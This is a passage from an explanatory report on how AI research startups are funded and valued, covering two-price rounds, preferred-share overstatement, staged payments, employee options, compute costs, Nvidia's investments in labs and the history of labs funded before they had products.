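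It is also unclear who got the low price. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Seattle venture firm Flying Fish made the first investment in the company, but that doesn't establish what price Flying Fish paid or whether other investors paid the same.

Experienced investors bought more than a fifth of the company at a $5.1 billion valuation, so that figure isn't false. The $3.2 billion figure reflects the average price all the investors paid, and the lab may never have been for sale at that price. The $5.1 billion figure better shows what new investors would pay in late April, while the $3.2 billion figure is better for judging how much investors as a group have risked for their stake.

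### How common are two-price rounds?

Ineffable's price gap is extreme. Serval, which makes AI software for company IT helpdesks, announced a valuation more than two and a half times its earlier one. StrictlyVC (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Serval announced a $75 million round led by Sequoia at a $1 billion valuation. Days earlier, Sequoia had taken part in a sale that valued the company at less than $400 million.

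Starcloud, which plans to put data centres in space, announced in March 2026 that it had raised $170 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream* reports that the venture firm Benchmark had bought the first tranche alone at a valuation of $250 million. Starcloud's press release mentioned two tranches but not the lower valuation.

A third company, Aaru, uses AI to simulate how consumers behave. Its lead investor, Redpoint, invested at a $450 million valuation, while the announced valuation was $1 billion. If half the money was invested at each valuation, the blended valuation was about $620 million. This is below the simple average of $725 million because a dollar buys more shares at the lower valuation.

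Estimates of how often deals have two prices vary widely. Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures told Newcomer that about 25% of the deals he had seen in recent months had two prices, and six other early-stage investors gave similar estimates. Lehot cites a much smaller number from Carta, which keeps share records for startups. Carta found 20 such deals over six to twelve months, with the pace picking up at the end of 2025.

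Thousands of startups raise money each year, so 20 deals would be a tiny fraction of the total. Both estimates could still be right. Moyer and the others mostly see early-stage deals that many investors want to join, where a famous firm has the most power to ask for a discount. They were also describing the summer of 2026, when the practice had had longer to spread. But the investors were relying on memory rather than a count, and Carta may have missed deals whose two parts looked like separate rounds. The practice is probably common among popular AI startups and rare elsewhere.

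Not every company hides the lower price. Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, raised $1.5 billion in June 2026 at valuations of $11 billion and $13 billion. Nasdaq Private Market's *Fast and Furious* (2026) attributes both figures to the company's press release.

### Is it deceptive?

In the summer of 2026, Brendan Foody started a public argument about announced valuations. Foody co-founded Mercor, a $10 billion company that finds experts to help train AI. Foody wrote on X about seeing half a dozen rounds in six months in which Sequoia invested in two tranches and "everyone pretends they only did the higher valuation". Foody said founders then misled their employees and used the higher figure to sell shares to angels (individuals who invest their own money). Foody called this the "sequoia scam".

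Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, admitted seeing some of this behaviour "approximately five times during my seven years at Sequoia", but thought the name was unfair. In his account, other investors are often willing to pay several times what Sequoia will pay for a popular company, usually in AI. The founders want both Sequoia's help and the higher price, so the company sells two tranches.

Foody and Maguire give very different accounts of how often Sequoia does this, and neither has published a list of deals. Newcomer found that the practice was becoming more common across the industry, which suggests that other firms do it too but doesn't show how many times Sequoia has done it.

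Maguire gives a good reason for two investors to pay different prices. A partner who spends years helping to build a company contributes something that a passive investor doesn't, and sellers in many markets give discounts to customers whose names attract others. Wesley Chan of FPV Ventures disagrees. In a remark reported by EquityZen, a marketplace for private-company shares, Chan said only airlines can get away with selling the same product at two prices.

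Foody's stronger complaint is about disclosure. As Powered by AI notes in another TechCrunch repost, Maguire didn't address what founders tell people who don't already know about the cheaper tranche. An angel who believes that Sequoia paid the full price may take that as evidence that the price is fair. Sequoia may in fact have refused to pay it, since by Maguire's own account the others were willing to pay "multiples above what we're willing to pay".

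The announced valuation can also mislead rivals and other investors. Chris Douvos of Ahoy Capital told the Journal that two-price rounds inflate valuations and that investors use them to "anoint a winner", according to Gizmodo's *Report Details the Sketchy Technique Allegedly Inflating Valuations of AI Companies*. A competitor may struggle to raise money or hire if everyone believes the best investors have already chosen another company at a billion dollars.

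If a company publishes both prices, as Baseten did, most of these objections disappear.

### Why preferred shares are worth more than common ones

A valuation can overstate a company's worth even when every investor in the round pays the same price per share, because it prices common shares as if they were preferred shares, which have the right to be paid first.

Suppose a lab with 9 million common shares has just sold 1 million preferred shares for $100 each, giving it an announced valuation of $1 billion. A buyer will later pay either $100 million or $1 billion for the lab, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

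| | Lab sells for $100 million | Lab sells for $1 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each preferred share receives | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Each common share receives | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Whole lab | $100 million | $1 billion | $550 million |

The investors paid a fair price, $100 for a share worth $100. But a common share is worth only $50, and the lab as a whole is worth $550 million. The announced valuation of $1 billion overstates the lab's value by 82% because it treats every share as worth $100.

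Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, made this correction for 135 American unicorns. They collected each company's certificate of incorporation, a legal filing that sets out the rights of every class of shares. They then modelled a wide range of possible exits, calculated what each class would receive, and used the results to find the total company value at which the newest preferred shares would be worth what investors had paid for them.

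Announced valuations were above this fair value for every company in the sample, by 48% on average and by more than 100% at 14 companies.

Some investors had much stronger rights than being repaid first. In Gornall and Strebulaev's 2017 working version, which has slightly different averages, 32% of the companies put their most recent investors ahead of all other investors, and 14% guaranteed them a minimum return if the company listed on the stock market. The payments company Square did both. In October 2014 it sold 9.7 million shares at $15.46. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares and options produced the widely reported valuation of $6 billion, but the model puts Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square listed a year later at $9 a share, the 2014 investors, unlike common shareholders, received enough extra shares to give them $18.56 worth for each share they had bought.

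Generous terms for new investors can even hide a fall in a company's value. In August 2008, during the financial crisis and after several failed launches, SpaceX sold shares at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round. It promised the new investors twice their money back before other shareholders were paid. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that SpaceX's fair value had dropped by 67%.

#### Does the 48% apply to neolabs?

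The study's findings probably don't apply exactly to neolabs. The unicorns in the study had an average of eight classes of shares, built up over many rounds, while a neolab that has raised money once or twice has only a few. Most of the terms neolab investors have negotiated are private or at least unreported. A fair value from a model also depends on assumptions, such as how much a company's value is likely to fluctuate, that nobody can check against a market price.

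The size of the overstatement also depends on what a failed lab would be worth. In the example, the right to be paid first is valuable because failure leaves $100 million for investors to claim. If the two possible outcomes were instead a worthless lab and one worth $2 billion, preferred and common shares would each be worth $100 on average, and the $1 billion valuation would be correct. The overstatement is therefore larger for a neolab that would fail with a lot of cash left, or with a team that a larger company wants to hire, than for one that would spend everything and close.

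Dividing Ineffable's blended valuation of $3.2 billion by 1.48 would give a number with no clear meaning. The blended figure averages what investors paid over two sales, while the method Gornall and Strebulaev used to get the 48% starts from the price of the newest shares.

### When investors pay in stages

Investors sometimes agree to pay part of the money now and the rest later, perhaps only if the company reaches a milestone such as a test result or a finished model. The company may still announce the full amount.

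Suppose a lab with 40 million shares announces that it has raised $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $5 billion. The price is $100 a share. Investors pay $500 million immediately and will pay another $500 million at the same price if the lab reaches a research milestone within a year.

If the lab misses the milestone, it receives only half of the announced money. Investors then own 11% of it instead of 20%, and its valuation at the agreed price is only $4.5 billion. The lab also has to raise more money just after missing the milestone, when its shares are probably worth less.

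If the lab succeeds, the price set for the second half of the investment may be too low. Suppose the result doubles the value of each share to $200. Investors can still buy 5 million shares for $500 million, and those shares are worth about $950 million even after the dilution the purchase causes. They end up with 20% of the lab, compared with about 16% if they had paid the new price for the second half. Their initial investment therefore also bought the right to invest more at the old price after good news, and the $5 billion valuation does not include the value of that right.

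Staged payments let investors risk less on an untested idea and give founders a promise of more money if it works. Oren Etzioni found that neolab investors usually pay one large sum at the start, so staging may distort these companies' valuations less often than two-price rounds and preferred stock do. Outsiders can't easily tell, because funding announcements rarely include a payment schedule. Ineffable last issued shares on May 8, eleven days after its announcement, but those shares could have gone to investors who paid late or to someone else.

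Valuations can also be reported before a sale closes. Project Prometheus, the Bezos-backed lab, topped Etzioni's list in May 2026 at $38 billion. It raised $12 billion at a $41 billion valuation in June, according to Nasdaq Private Market, but its earlier public filings implied a valuation in the low single-digit billions. The $38 billion may therefore have come from reports of a deal that had not yet closed. If so, the nine companies on the list without products were worth about $70 billion at the prices of completed sales, rather than $104 billion.

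### What the headline means for employees

Startup employees usually receive options, which let them buy common shares later at a fixed exercise price. An option with a $20 exercise price is worth $30 if the shares are eventually worth $50, and nothing if they are worth less than $20.

In the United States, an employee can face extra tax if an option's exercise price is below the shares' fair market value when the company grants it. Startups therefore hire independent appraisers to estimate that value, a process called a 409A valuation after the section of the tax code. (Ineffable is British and mainly has to follow different rules.) Jason Woo of Armanino, a firm that does these appraisals, told TechCrunch that option prices should reflect the blended value of all the tranches, not the headline figure. This is a fair defence of two-price rounds, since employees shouldn't have to pay more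 for their shares just because a few investors paid a very high price.

Appraisers also account for common shares having fewer rights, and their estimates tend to be low. Gornall and Strebulaev point out that these appraisals are done to satisfy the tax authorities, and that a lower value means less tax. They cite figures from eShares, an appraisal provider, which imply that a common share in a typical Series C company is worth about 35% of what the latest investors paid per share.

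A low exercise price helps employees, but they can't tell from it what their options will be worth. Many estimate the value by subtracting the exercise price from the price investors paid. For a Square option with an exercise price of $9.11 in 2014, that method gives a little over $6, while Gornall and Strebulaev's model gives $2.85.

#### A sale below the headline price

The two-price lab from the start of this section shows how an employee can lose out. Investors paid $20 million for 2 million early shares and $200 million for 2.5 million late ones, and the announced valuation was $1 billion. Suppose an employee has options on 10,000 of the 8 million common shares, exercisable at $20 each. Investors in each tranche can take their money back or convert to common shares, whichever pays more.

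| Lab sells for | Early shares receive | Late shares receive | Each common share receives | Employee's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $320 million | $400 million | $160 | $1.4 million |
| $1 billion | $160 million | $200 million | $80 | $600,000 |
| $500 million | $60 million | $200 million | $30 | $100,000 |
| $300 million | $20 million | $200 million | $10 | nothing |

If the company sells for $500 million, half the announced valuation, the owners of the late shares first take back their $200 million. That leaves $300 million for the other 10 million shares, or $30 each. The employee gets a sixth of the gain that the announced valuation implied, and the early shares still triple in value.

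At $300 million, the employee gets nothing and every investor recovers their money. In a starker real example from Gornall and Strebulaev, the online retailer Wish had a valuation of about $3.7 billion in 2015, but a $750 million sale would have repaid preferred shareholders in full and left common shareholders with nothing.

The employee's gain also depends on the appraisal. An exercise price of $20 values common shares at 41% of the lab's blended price of about $49. If the appraiser had applied the same percentage to the headline price of $80, the exercise price would have been about $33, and the employee would have made nothing from the $500 million sale either.

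#### Joining after the price has risen

A high headline valuation can make a job offer look more valuable, but it leaves the shares less room to grow. David Katz of Radical Ventures told Fortune (2024) that startups are anxious to hire researchers before the next jump in valuation, because hiring may be harder afterwards. Ineffable confirmed in September 2026 that it had hired six new "cofounders", a little over four months after it announced its large round. Even without further dilution, Ineffable would have to become worth $51 billion for shares priced at the headline valuation to rise tenfold. For buyers in its first sale, the same gain required a value of only $660 million. The new cofounders' terms are not public and may be better than the headline price implies.

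The announced valuation is also the benchmark for the next round. If the example lab sells new shares at $60, the lead investor, who paid less than $18 on average, has a large gain on paper, and so do investors as a group. But $60 is 25% below the last announced price, so employees, recruits and the press will see a down round. The investors who paid $80 may also have the right to extra shares when the price falls, which would dilute the employees further.

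## What is the money spent on, and why do chipmakers supply so much of it?

Neolabs spend most of their money on compute and much of the rest on pay. The chipmaker Nvidia invests in more AI model companies than any venture capital firm does. Its stakes help it win customers, give it an early look at new research and may rise in value. Some of the money it invests also returns to it as chip sales, so Nvidia is funding part of the demand for its own chips.

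### What a lab pays for

Compute typically takes well over half of a neolab's budget, according to Radical Ventures. Researchers use the compute for many small experiments and a few large training runs. A startup usually rents its chips from a cloud company, which owns the data centre and charges for each chip by the hour.

Suppose a lab rents 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each and runs them all year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rent is 10,000 × 8,760 × $2.50, or $219 million. The $2.50 is illustrative, and the real price depends on the type of chip, the length of the contract and current demand.

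At that rate, the $180 million that Flapping Airplanes raised in January 2026 would rent 10,000 chips for about ten months, and the $1 billion it raised in October would rent them for about four and a half years. The table adds the cost of 24 employees, roughly the lab's size in October, at an assumed $1 million a year each.

| Chips rented | Yearly cost, with staff | $180 million lasts | $1 billion lasts |
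|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $46 million | 3.9 years | 22 years |
| 10,000 | $243 million | 9 months | 4.1 years |
| 50,000 | $1.1 billion | 2 months | 11 months |

How long the money lasts therefore depends mostly on the kind of research. A lab that tests its ideas on small models could have worked for years on the money from January alone. A lab that has to show its method works at the scale of a frontier model could spend $1 billion in less than a year.

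With 10,000 chips, compute makes up 90% of this small lab's costs. For compute to fall to 70%, the lab would have to spend about $94 million a year on everything else, or $3.9 million per employee. That is plausible for a lab full of famous researchers, but much less plausible for one that hires students.

Labs also need to know that they will have chips next year, which gives them a reason to raise money long before they spend it. Radical writes that guaranteed access to compute for several years has replaced capital as the real constraint, and that a lab with this access could outpace a richer lab without it. A three-year contract for the 10,000 chips would cost $657 million. Flapping Airplanes could not have paid for that from its January round, but it could after October.

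Long contracts are also risky. If the market price fell to $1.50 an hour, a lab that had agreed to pay $2.50 would overpay by about $88 million a year, and a competitor that had waited could do the same research for less.

In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a far larger commitment, to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, called Vera Rubin, starting in early 2027. Companies often measure large data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is about the output of a big nuclear reactor. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour would cost about $11 billion a year, more than five times the $2 billion the lab had raised in 2025. The lab will need customers, loans or much more investment to use them all.

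### How much have chipmakers invested?

Nvidia had invested in nine of the twelve companies that Etzioni listed in GeekWire in May 2026, all except Project Prometheus, Physical Intelligence and Unconventional AI. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, had invested in Thinking Machines, World Labs and Recursive Superintelligence, each time alongside Nvidia. Samsung, which makes memory chips, had backed AMI Labs. Google, which designs its own AI chips, had backed Ineffable Intelligence, and its parent company, Alphabet, had backed Safe Superintelligence.

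These names show how widely chipmakers invest, but not how much. Each round on Etzioni's list had ten to twenty investors, so some of Nvidia's stakes may have been small. Together, the nine labs had raised about $11.9 billion from all their investors.

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia announced a long-term partnership with Safe Superintelligence and a "substantial investment" in the lab (Nvidia, 2026). The companies did not disclose the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Reuters that it was $5 billion (Seetharaman, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*). That is more than the $3 billion the lab had previously raised from all its investors, including Nvidia. If the lab's valuation was still $32 billion before the deal, $5 billion would have bought 13.5% of the lab.

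Safe Superintelligence said it would use the money to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months because its research had become "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). At $2.50 per chip per hour, $5 billion would rent about 228,000 chips for one year or 76,000 for three.

Nvidia also made what Thinking Machines called a "significant investment" as part of their March agreement, and in September it was in talks to invest again. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) describes a planned round of $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The venture firm Accel would lead the round, and Nvidia would supply about half of the money. Many articles gave a figure of $1 billion because they relied on the first version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*,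 which the outlet later updated.

On those terms, Nvidia would put in $2.5 billion to $3 billion for about 6% of the company, in addition to whatever it bought in March. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, which had described the talks to its own investors. The round was still only a plan.

### What does Nvidia gain?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has defended the company's investments in AI developers as a way to make sure its chips run all the best models. "We run OpenAI, we run Anthropic, we run xAI," Huang said in November 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025).

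The Safe Superintelligence deal fits this explanation well. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the lab had relied mainly on Google's chips, called TPUs. The investment therefore helped Nvidia win a customer from Google, which already had a stake in the lab. Winning customers early matters because researchers write a lot of software for one type of chip, and moving it to another takes months of engineering.

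Nvidia also learns what researchers may need from future chips. In its announcement, Nvidia said it had "rare access" to Safe Superintelligence's secret research before investing, and the two companies plan to work together on Nvidia's current and future systems. Thinking Machines has agreed to a similar collaboration. A chip takes years to design, so learning early about a new way to train AI could be worth a great deal to Nvidia, even if the lab that invented it never makes money.

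Nvidia had access to the research, and its engineers can judge an AI experiment better than most investors, so its decision to make the deal is some evidence that the research is promising. But two people told Reuters that the deal came together within weeks, which is little time to assess two years of work, and Nvidia had good reasons to want this customer anyway.

The shares may also be a hedge. Several neolabs hope to build AI that needs far less compute. If one succeeds, Nvidia might sell fewer chips to everyone else, but a stake in that lab would make up for some of the loss.

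Nvidia can easily afford these investments. In its quarterly filing, it reported a net profit of $59.7 billion for the three months to July 26, 2026. In its next results, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so $5 billion is about four days' sales.

### How the money returns to Nvidia

Suppose Nvidia pays $1 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it.

1. The lab spends $700 million on renting compute from a cloud company, and $300 million on pay and other costs.
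2. The cloud company spends $400 million of its rent on Nvidia chips. The other $300 million covers electricity, buildings, other equipment and the cloud company's profit.
3. Nvidia records $400 million in sales. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after the cost of making the products, was 75% in the quarter to July 2026, so it earns a gross profit of $300 million.

In practice, the cloud company usually buys the chips first and recovers the cost from several years of rent, but the money follows the same route. Nvidia ends up with shares it bought for $1 billion and offsets part of that cost with $300 million of gross profit.

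Even if the lab spent the whole $1 billion on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would earn a gross profit of $750 million, so the shares would still cost it $250 million. Etzioni's claim that Nvidia invests at "near-zero marginal cost" therefore seems exaggerated.

In the most explicit plan of this kind, Nvidia said in 2025 that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a frontier lab, as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Lanka Business Online's *NVIDIA and OpenAI Announce 'the Biggest AI Infrastructure Project in History'* (2025) explains that Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt, which works out at up to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia said at the time that the companies still had to finalise the details.

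The announcements about Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence also combine an investment with access to chips. Neither says that the investment depends on how many chips the lab buys, but a lab that has just announced a partnership with Nvidia is unlikely to spend the money on a competitor's chips.

### Do these deals inflate demand and prices?

Critics call this circular financing. They worry that Nvidia's sales make demand for AI look stronger than it is, because some customers are spending Nvidia's own money. They also worry that labs have higher valuations than they would if all their investors wanted only a financial return.

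Whether the first criticism is right depends on how scarce chips are. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, another customer would have bought any chip that goes to a neolab, so the investment changes who gets the chip but adds nothing to Nvidia's sales. Nvidia would have earned the $300 million of gross profit in the example anyway, so its shares in the lab cost it the full $1 billion. If Nvidia has chips to spare, the lab's purchases are extra sales that Nvidia has partly paid for itself.

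Chips seem to have been scarce in 2026. Nvidia's revenue from August to October was 103% higher than a year earlier, and Radical describes compute as harder to secure than money. Radical invests in companies that need compute, but so do many of its competitors, and a shortage is bad for their labs. Nobody knows how long the shortage will last. In Nvidia's results for the quarter to July, Huang named "a golden age of new AI labs and startups" as one reason that demand was accelerating. If those labs ran out of money just as the supply of chips caught up, some of this demand would disappear.

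Neolabs alone are too small to account for much of Nvidia's growth. The 119 labs that Leonis Capital studied had raised $94.3 billion in total, less than the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's data-centre business took in from August to October 2026 alone.

Nvidia's spending on shares in other companies totaled $42.4 billion in the six months to July 26, 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. The 2026 spending equaled 24% of Nvidia's revenue for those six months. It probably doesn't include the $5 billion for Safe Superintelligence, because the companies announced that deal the day after the period ended. Most of the $42.4 billion must have gone to companies other than the nine labs on Etzioni's list, because those labs had raised only $11.9 billion in total from all investors by May. The risk of circular financing therefore comes mainly from much larger companies.

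In the late 1990s, makers of telecoms equipment also financed their customers, lending them money to buy the equipment, and lost heavily when many of them went bankrupt. Nvidia is buying shares in the labs, which have no debt to it that they could default on. But if AI research became much less fashionable, Nvidia could still lose both the value of its shares in the labs and its chip sales to them.

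#### The effect on valuations

The second criticism, about the labs' valuations, is stronger. In the example, if Nvidia would not otherwise have sold the chips, it would break even on its $1 billion of shares even if they were worth only $700 million. It could therefore pay up to 43% more for the shares than a venture firm that would gain nothing from the chip sales. Nvidia may also value seeing the lab's research, which is less useful to an investor that doesn't make chips.

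A price set by Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence of what a lab's research is worth than one set by a venture firm. This matters less for the planned Thinking Machines round, because Accel would lead it and presumably pay the same price as Nvidia. The Safe Superintelligence announcement names no other new investor, and the companies did not publish a valuation.

Nvidia also has a reason to welcome a high price in a lab's next funding round, because higher valuations increase its reported profit. When a private company that Nvidia partly owns sells new shares at a higher price, Nvidia raises the value of its stake to match and counts the increase as income. By July 2026 these unrealised gains had reached $9.1 billion, which is small compared with the $118 billion Nvidia earned in the first half of the year.

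In November 2026, US newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating Nvidia's accounting. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*, the investigation was at an early stage and the Wall Street Journal could not determine its focus. The investigation may be unrelated to the labs, so it doesn't support either criticism.

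#### Why labs accept the money

A lab's founders mainly need enough chips to test their idea. A venture firm can give them $1 billion, but they may still have to wait behind larger customers for chips. An investment from Nvidia can come with the chips. Sutskever said in Nvidia's July announcement that "a big NVIDIA computer" would let his lab scale up its research.

This is a good defence of the deals from the labs' point of view, but the criticisms can also be true. A shortage gives Nvidia a lot of influence over which labs can run large experiments. Labs without its support may find it harder to compete, even if their ideas are better. The labs Nvidia chose would then succeed partly because it chose them, which is presumably what Etzioni means by calling the company a "kingmaker".

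### The cost of researchers

A few researchers can cost as much as a large computer. Clark reported that the biggest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire individual AI experts. At $300 million, a company could rent the 10,000 chips from the first example for over 16 months.

An offer of this size can make sense for a company that already spends heavily on compute. If it spends $10 billion a year and one researcher finds a way to do the same work with 3% less compute, it saves $300 million in the first year. A neolab with 10,000 chips would save less than $7 million from the same discovery, so it can't justify the same pay.

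Neolabs therefore offer shares that could become very valuable, and founders and early employees usually earn them over about four years. Suppose a co-founder is due 3% of a lab valued at $12 billion, a stake worth $360 million on paper. If they leave after one year, they keep $90 million of it and give up $270 million.

The co-founder's $270 million stake is a weaker reason to stay than it appears, because the company may fail, while a large company can offer cash or shares that are easy to sell. If the co-founder thinks the lab has a one-in-four chance of keeping its value and will otherwise be worth nothing, the stake is worth about $68 million on average. An offer of $300 million is then much better, even for someone who believes in the research. In Radical's pessimistic scenario for neolabs, staff leave for established companies that offer ten times the pay.

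### The departures from Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines is the best-known example of a lab that has struggled to keep its people. It lost one co-founder to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026, and more people left later that year. According to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, a Russian news report from November 2026, a third of the team had left in total, some of them for Meta.

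Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross, who had founded the lab with Sutskever and Daniel Levy, left for Meta's new AI unit in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Sutskever replaced him as chief executive.

Some investors have become more cautious about founders and now ask whether they will stay for ten years, as Munichiello of GV told Clark. Thinking Machines' failure to raise money at a $50 billion valuation may be another sign of caution. Investors were discussing the fundraising in late 2025, between the first departure and the next two. But it is unclear whether the departures deterred investors or people left partly because the lab was having trouble raising money. The $50 billion price may also have been too high for reasons unrelated to staff.

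Since then, investors have discussed much higher valuations for both labs than in their early rounds. Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines two months after the January departures. By September the lab was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, more than three times its 2025 valuation of $12 billion, and it was still preparing the round in November. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence a year after Gross left.

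This is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors in neolabs pay mainly for the founding team. If they did, losing several founders should have lowered the price. Perhaps only a few people matter to investors, and Murati and Sutskever are worth more to them than everyone who left. Or investors may value other things Thinking Machines had acquired, such as its agreement for a gigawatt of chips and a tool that researchers were using. Nvidia was the largest investor in both cases, and a supplier may care less about departures than a venture firm does, because whoever stays will still need chips.

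### Where the researchers come from

By Radical's count, more than 40 neolab founders previously worked at DeepMind, more than at the other three frontier labs combined. Radical's explanation is that successes such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, attracted many of the best researchers to DeepMind over the past decade, and that some of them now want to run their own projects.

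DeepMind is older than OpenAI and Anthropic and has employed a great many researchers, so it would produce more founders even if the same proportion left each company. The number therefore doesn't show that people at DeepMind are especially likely to leave. The pattern is similar in Etzioni's smaller list, where former DeepMind researchers lead four of the twelve companies and former OpenAI researchers lead two.

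People also leave neolabs for large companies, as the departures for Meta and OpenAI show. A researcher can leave a large company, help start a neolab and return to a large company on much better pay within two years. Hiring researchers back individually is often cheaper for the large companies than buying the whole lab, but the neolab's investors get nothing from those hires.

#### Are universities losing their researchers?

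Some neolab founders are professors, including Fei-Fei Li of World Labs and Noah Goodman, a co-founder of Humans&, both from Stanford. Others are students. Radical reports that Stanford, Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Harvard, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon are now producing teams who meet during their studies and raise money without having worked in industry. Flapping Airplanes nearly fits this description, since its backers mention a previous job at a technology company for only one founder, Smith.

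A new PhD who wanted to work on large AI models usually had to join a company that owned enough chips. Investors now pay for the chips directly, so new PhDs can skip that step, as well as the years when they might have taught or supervised others.

There seems to be no public count of how many academics have left for neolabs. The strongest claim that universities are suffering is still Ermon's remark to Clark about unusually high turnover. Ermon is well placed to judge, but his experience at Stanford, which is among the universities closest to Silicon Valley, may not be typical of other universities.

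The founders alone are too few to empty university departments. Leonis found 284 founders at the 119 labs it studied, spread over several years and countries, and some of them came from companies. The effect could still be large in a few places, because when a professor who supervises ten PhD students leaves for good, those students and all who would have followed them lose that training. Employees probably matter more than founders in total, but most labs don't publish where their staff came from.

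Neolabs are also not the only cause of the problem. Google, Meta and OpenAI were hiring professors and new PhDs long before 2024, and they still have far more money to do it with. Some people who join a neolab would otherwise have gone to one of those companies, so the university would have lost them anyway. Measuring the neolabs' own effect would require finding out what their recruits would have done instead.

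## What happened to earlier companies funded before they had a product?

A few AI labs that began without a product became very valuable, but they started with much less money, and usually at lower valuations, than today's neolabs. Larger companies later hired the founders of several other such labs. There are far more cases in biotechnology, where most companies lost value but a few gained more than the others lost.

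| Company | Money raised | First product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | £42 million | None before its sale | Google bought it in 2014 for about £400 million |
| OpenAI | About $1.1 billion before its first product | After four and a half years | Worth about $500 billion when it restructured in 2025 |
| Anthropic | About $700 million before its first product | After about two years | Now worth hundreds of billions |
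| Inflection | $1.3 billion | After about a year | Microsoft hired its founders in 2024 |
| Adept | $415 million | None on general sale | Amazon hired several of its founders in 2024 |
| Character.AI | $193 million | Within a year | Google hired its founders in 2024, and it went bankrupt in 2026 |
| Magic Leap | $3.5 billion | After about eight years | Its headset flopped |
| Quibi | $1.75 billion | In under two years | It closed after six months |

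### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Startup-Book's *Two great recent startup stories* (2025) lists funding rounds of £2 million in February 2011, £15 million the following winter and £25 million in 2013. The rounds totaled £42 million, about $67 million at the time.

DeepMind's last funding round probably valued it at about £78 million. This rough estimate excludes staff options. The company's accounts and the filings listed in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* imply about 15.5 million shares at roughly £5 each.

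DeepMind apparently had no revenue when Google bought it in January 2014, but Google paid nearly ten times what investors had put in. Peter Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund owned 27% of the shares. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* values that stake at about $164 million, based on a slightly lower reported price of $600 million.

Many neolab investors today would take heavy losses if their companies sold for what Google paid for DeepMind. Flapping Airplanes had raised nearly twice that much by October 2026.

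DeepMind sold itself to Google partly because it was running short of money. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay about Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, says that Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis also disliked fundraising. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook mainly because Google could credibly promise enough compute.

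Google's money mattered a great deal to DeepMind. In 2015 DeepMind lost £54.3 million, more than it had raised from investors in all the years before Google bought it. Its best-known achievements, AlphaGo and AlphaFold, also came after the sale. DeepMind is therefore good evidence that a research lab can be worth buying, but not that it can support itself financially. Even a rich owner doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, and Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, describes a lab that again has to prove it can keep pace, this time without Hassabis.

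#### When did OpenAI start selling?

OpenAI had no consumer product for its first seven years, but it was selling to businesses more than two years before ChatGPT. Etzioni leaves out those sales when he writes in GeekWire that the company had "only research to show for it" in those seven years.

In June 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to its models and receive a reply. It was free for two months and open only to selected customers, but the company meant it to bring in revenue, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. That September, OpenAI (2020) described the API as its first commercial product, said it had received tens of thousands of applications for access, and licensed its GPT-3 model to Microsoft.

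OpenAI's early API was about as available as Thinking Machines' Tinker was in May 2026, and Etzioni did not count Tinker as a product. By his strict test, OpenAI might still have had no product in the summer of 2020, but its investors could see that developers wanted what it had made.

#### How much did they raise, and at what price?

Elon Musk pledged $1 billion to OpenAI when it was a non-profit but gave only about $38 million, according to court testimony in Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Khosla Ventures became OpenAI's first venture capital investor in 2019, with $50 million. Microsoft had invested $1 billion by the time the API was released, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Tests Commercial Version of Its AI Language System*. Including smaller donations, OpenAI received about $1.1 billion before releasing the API, its first product,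 which is slightly less than Flapping Airplanes raised in its first year.

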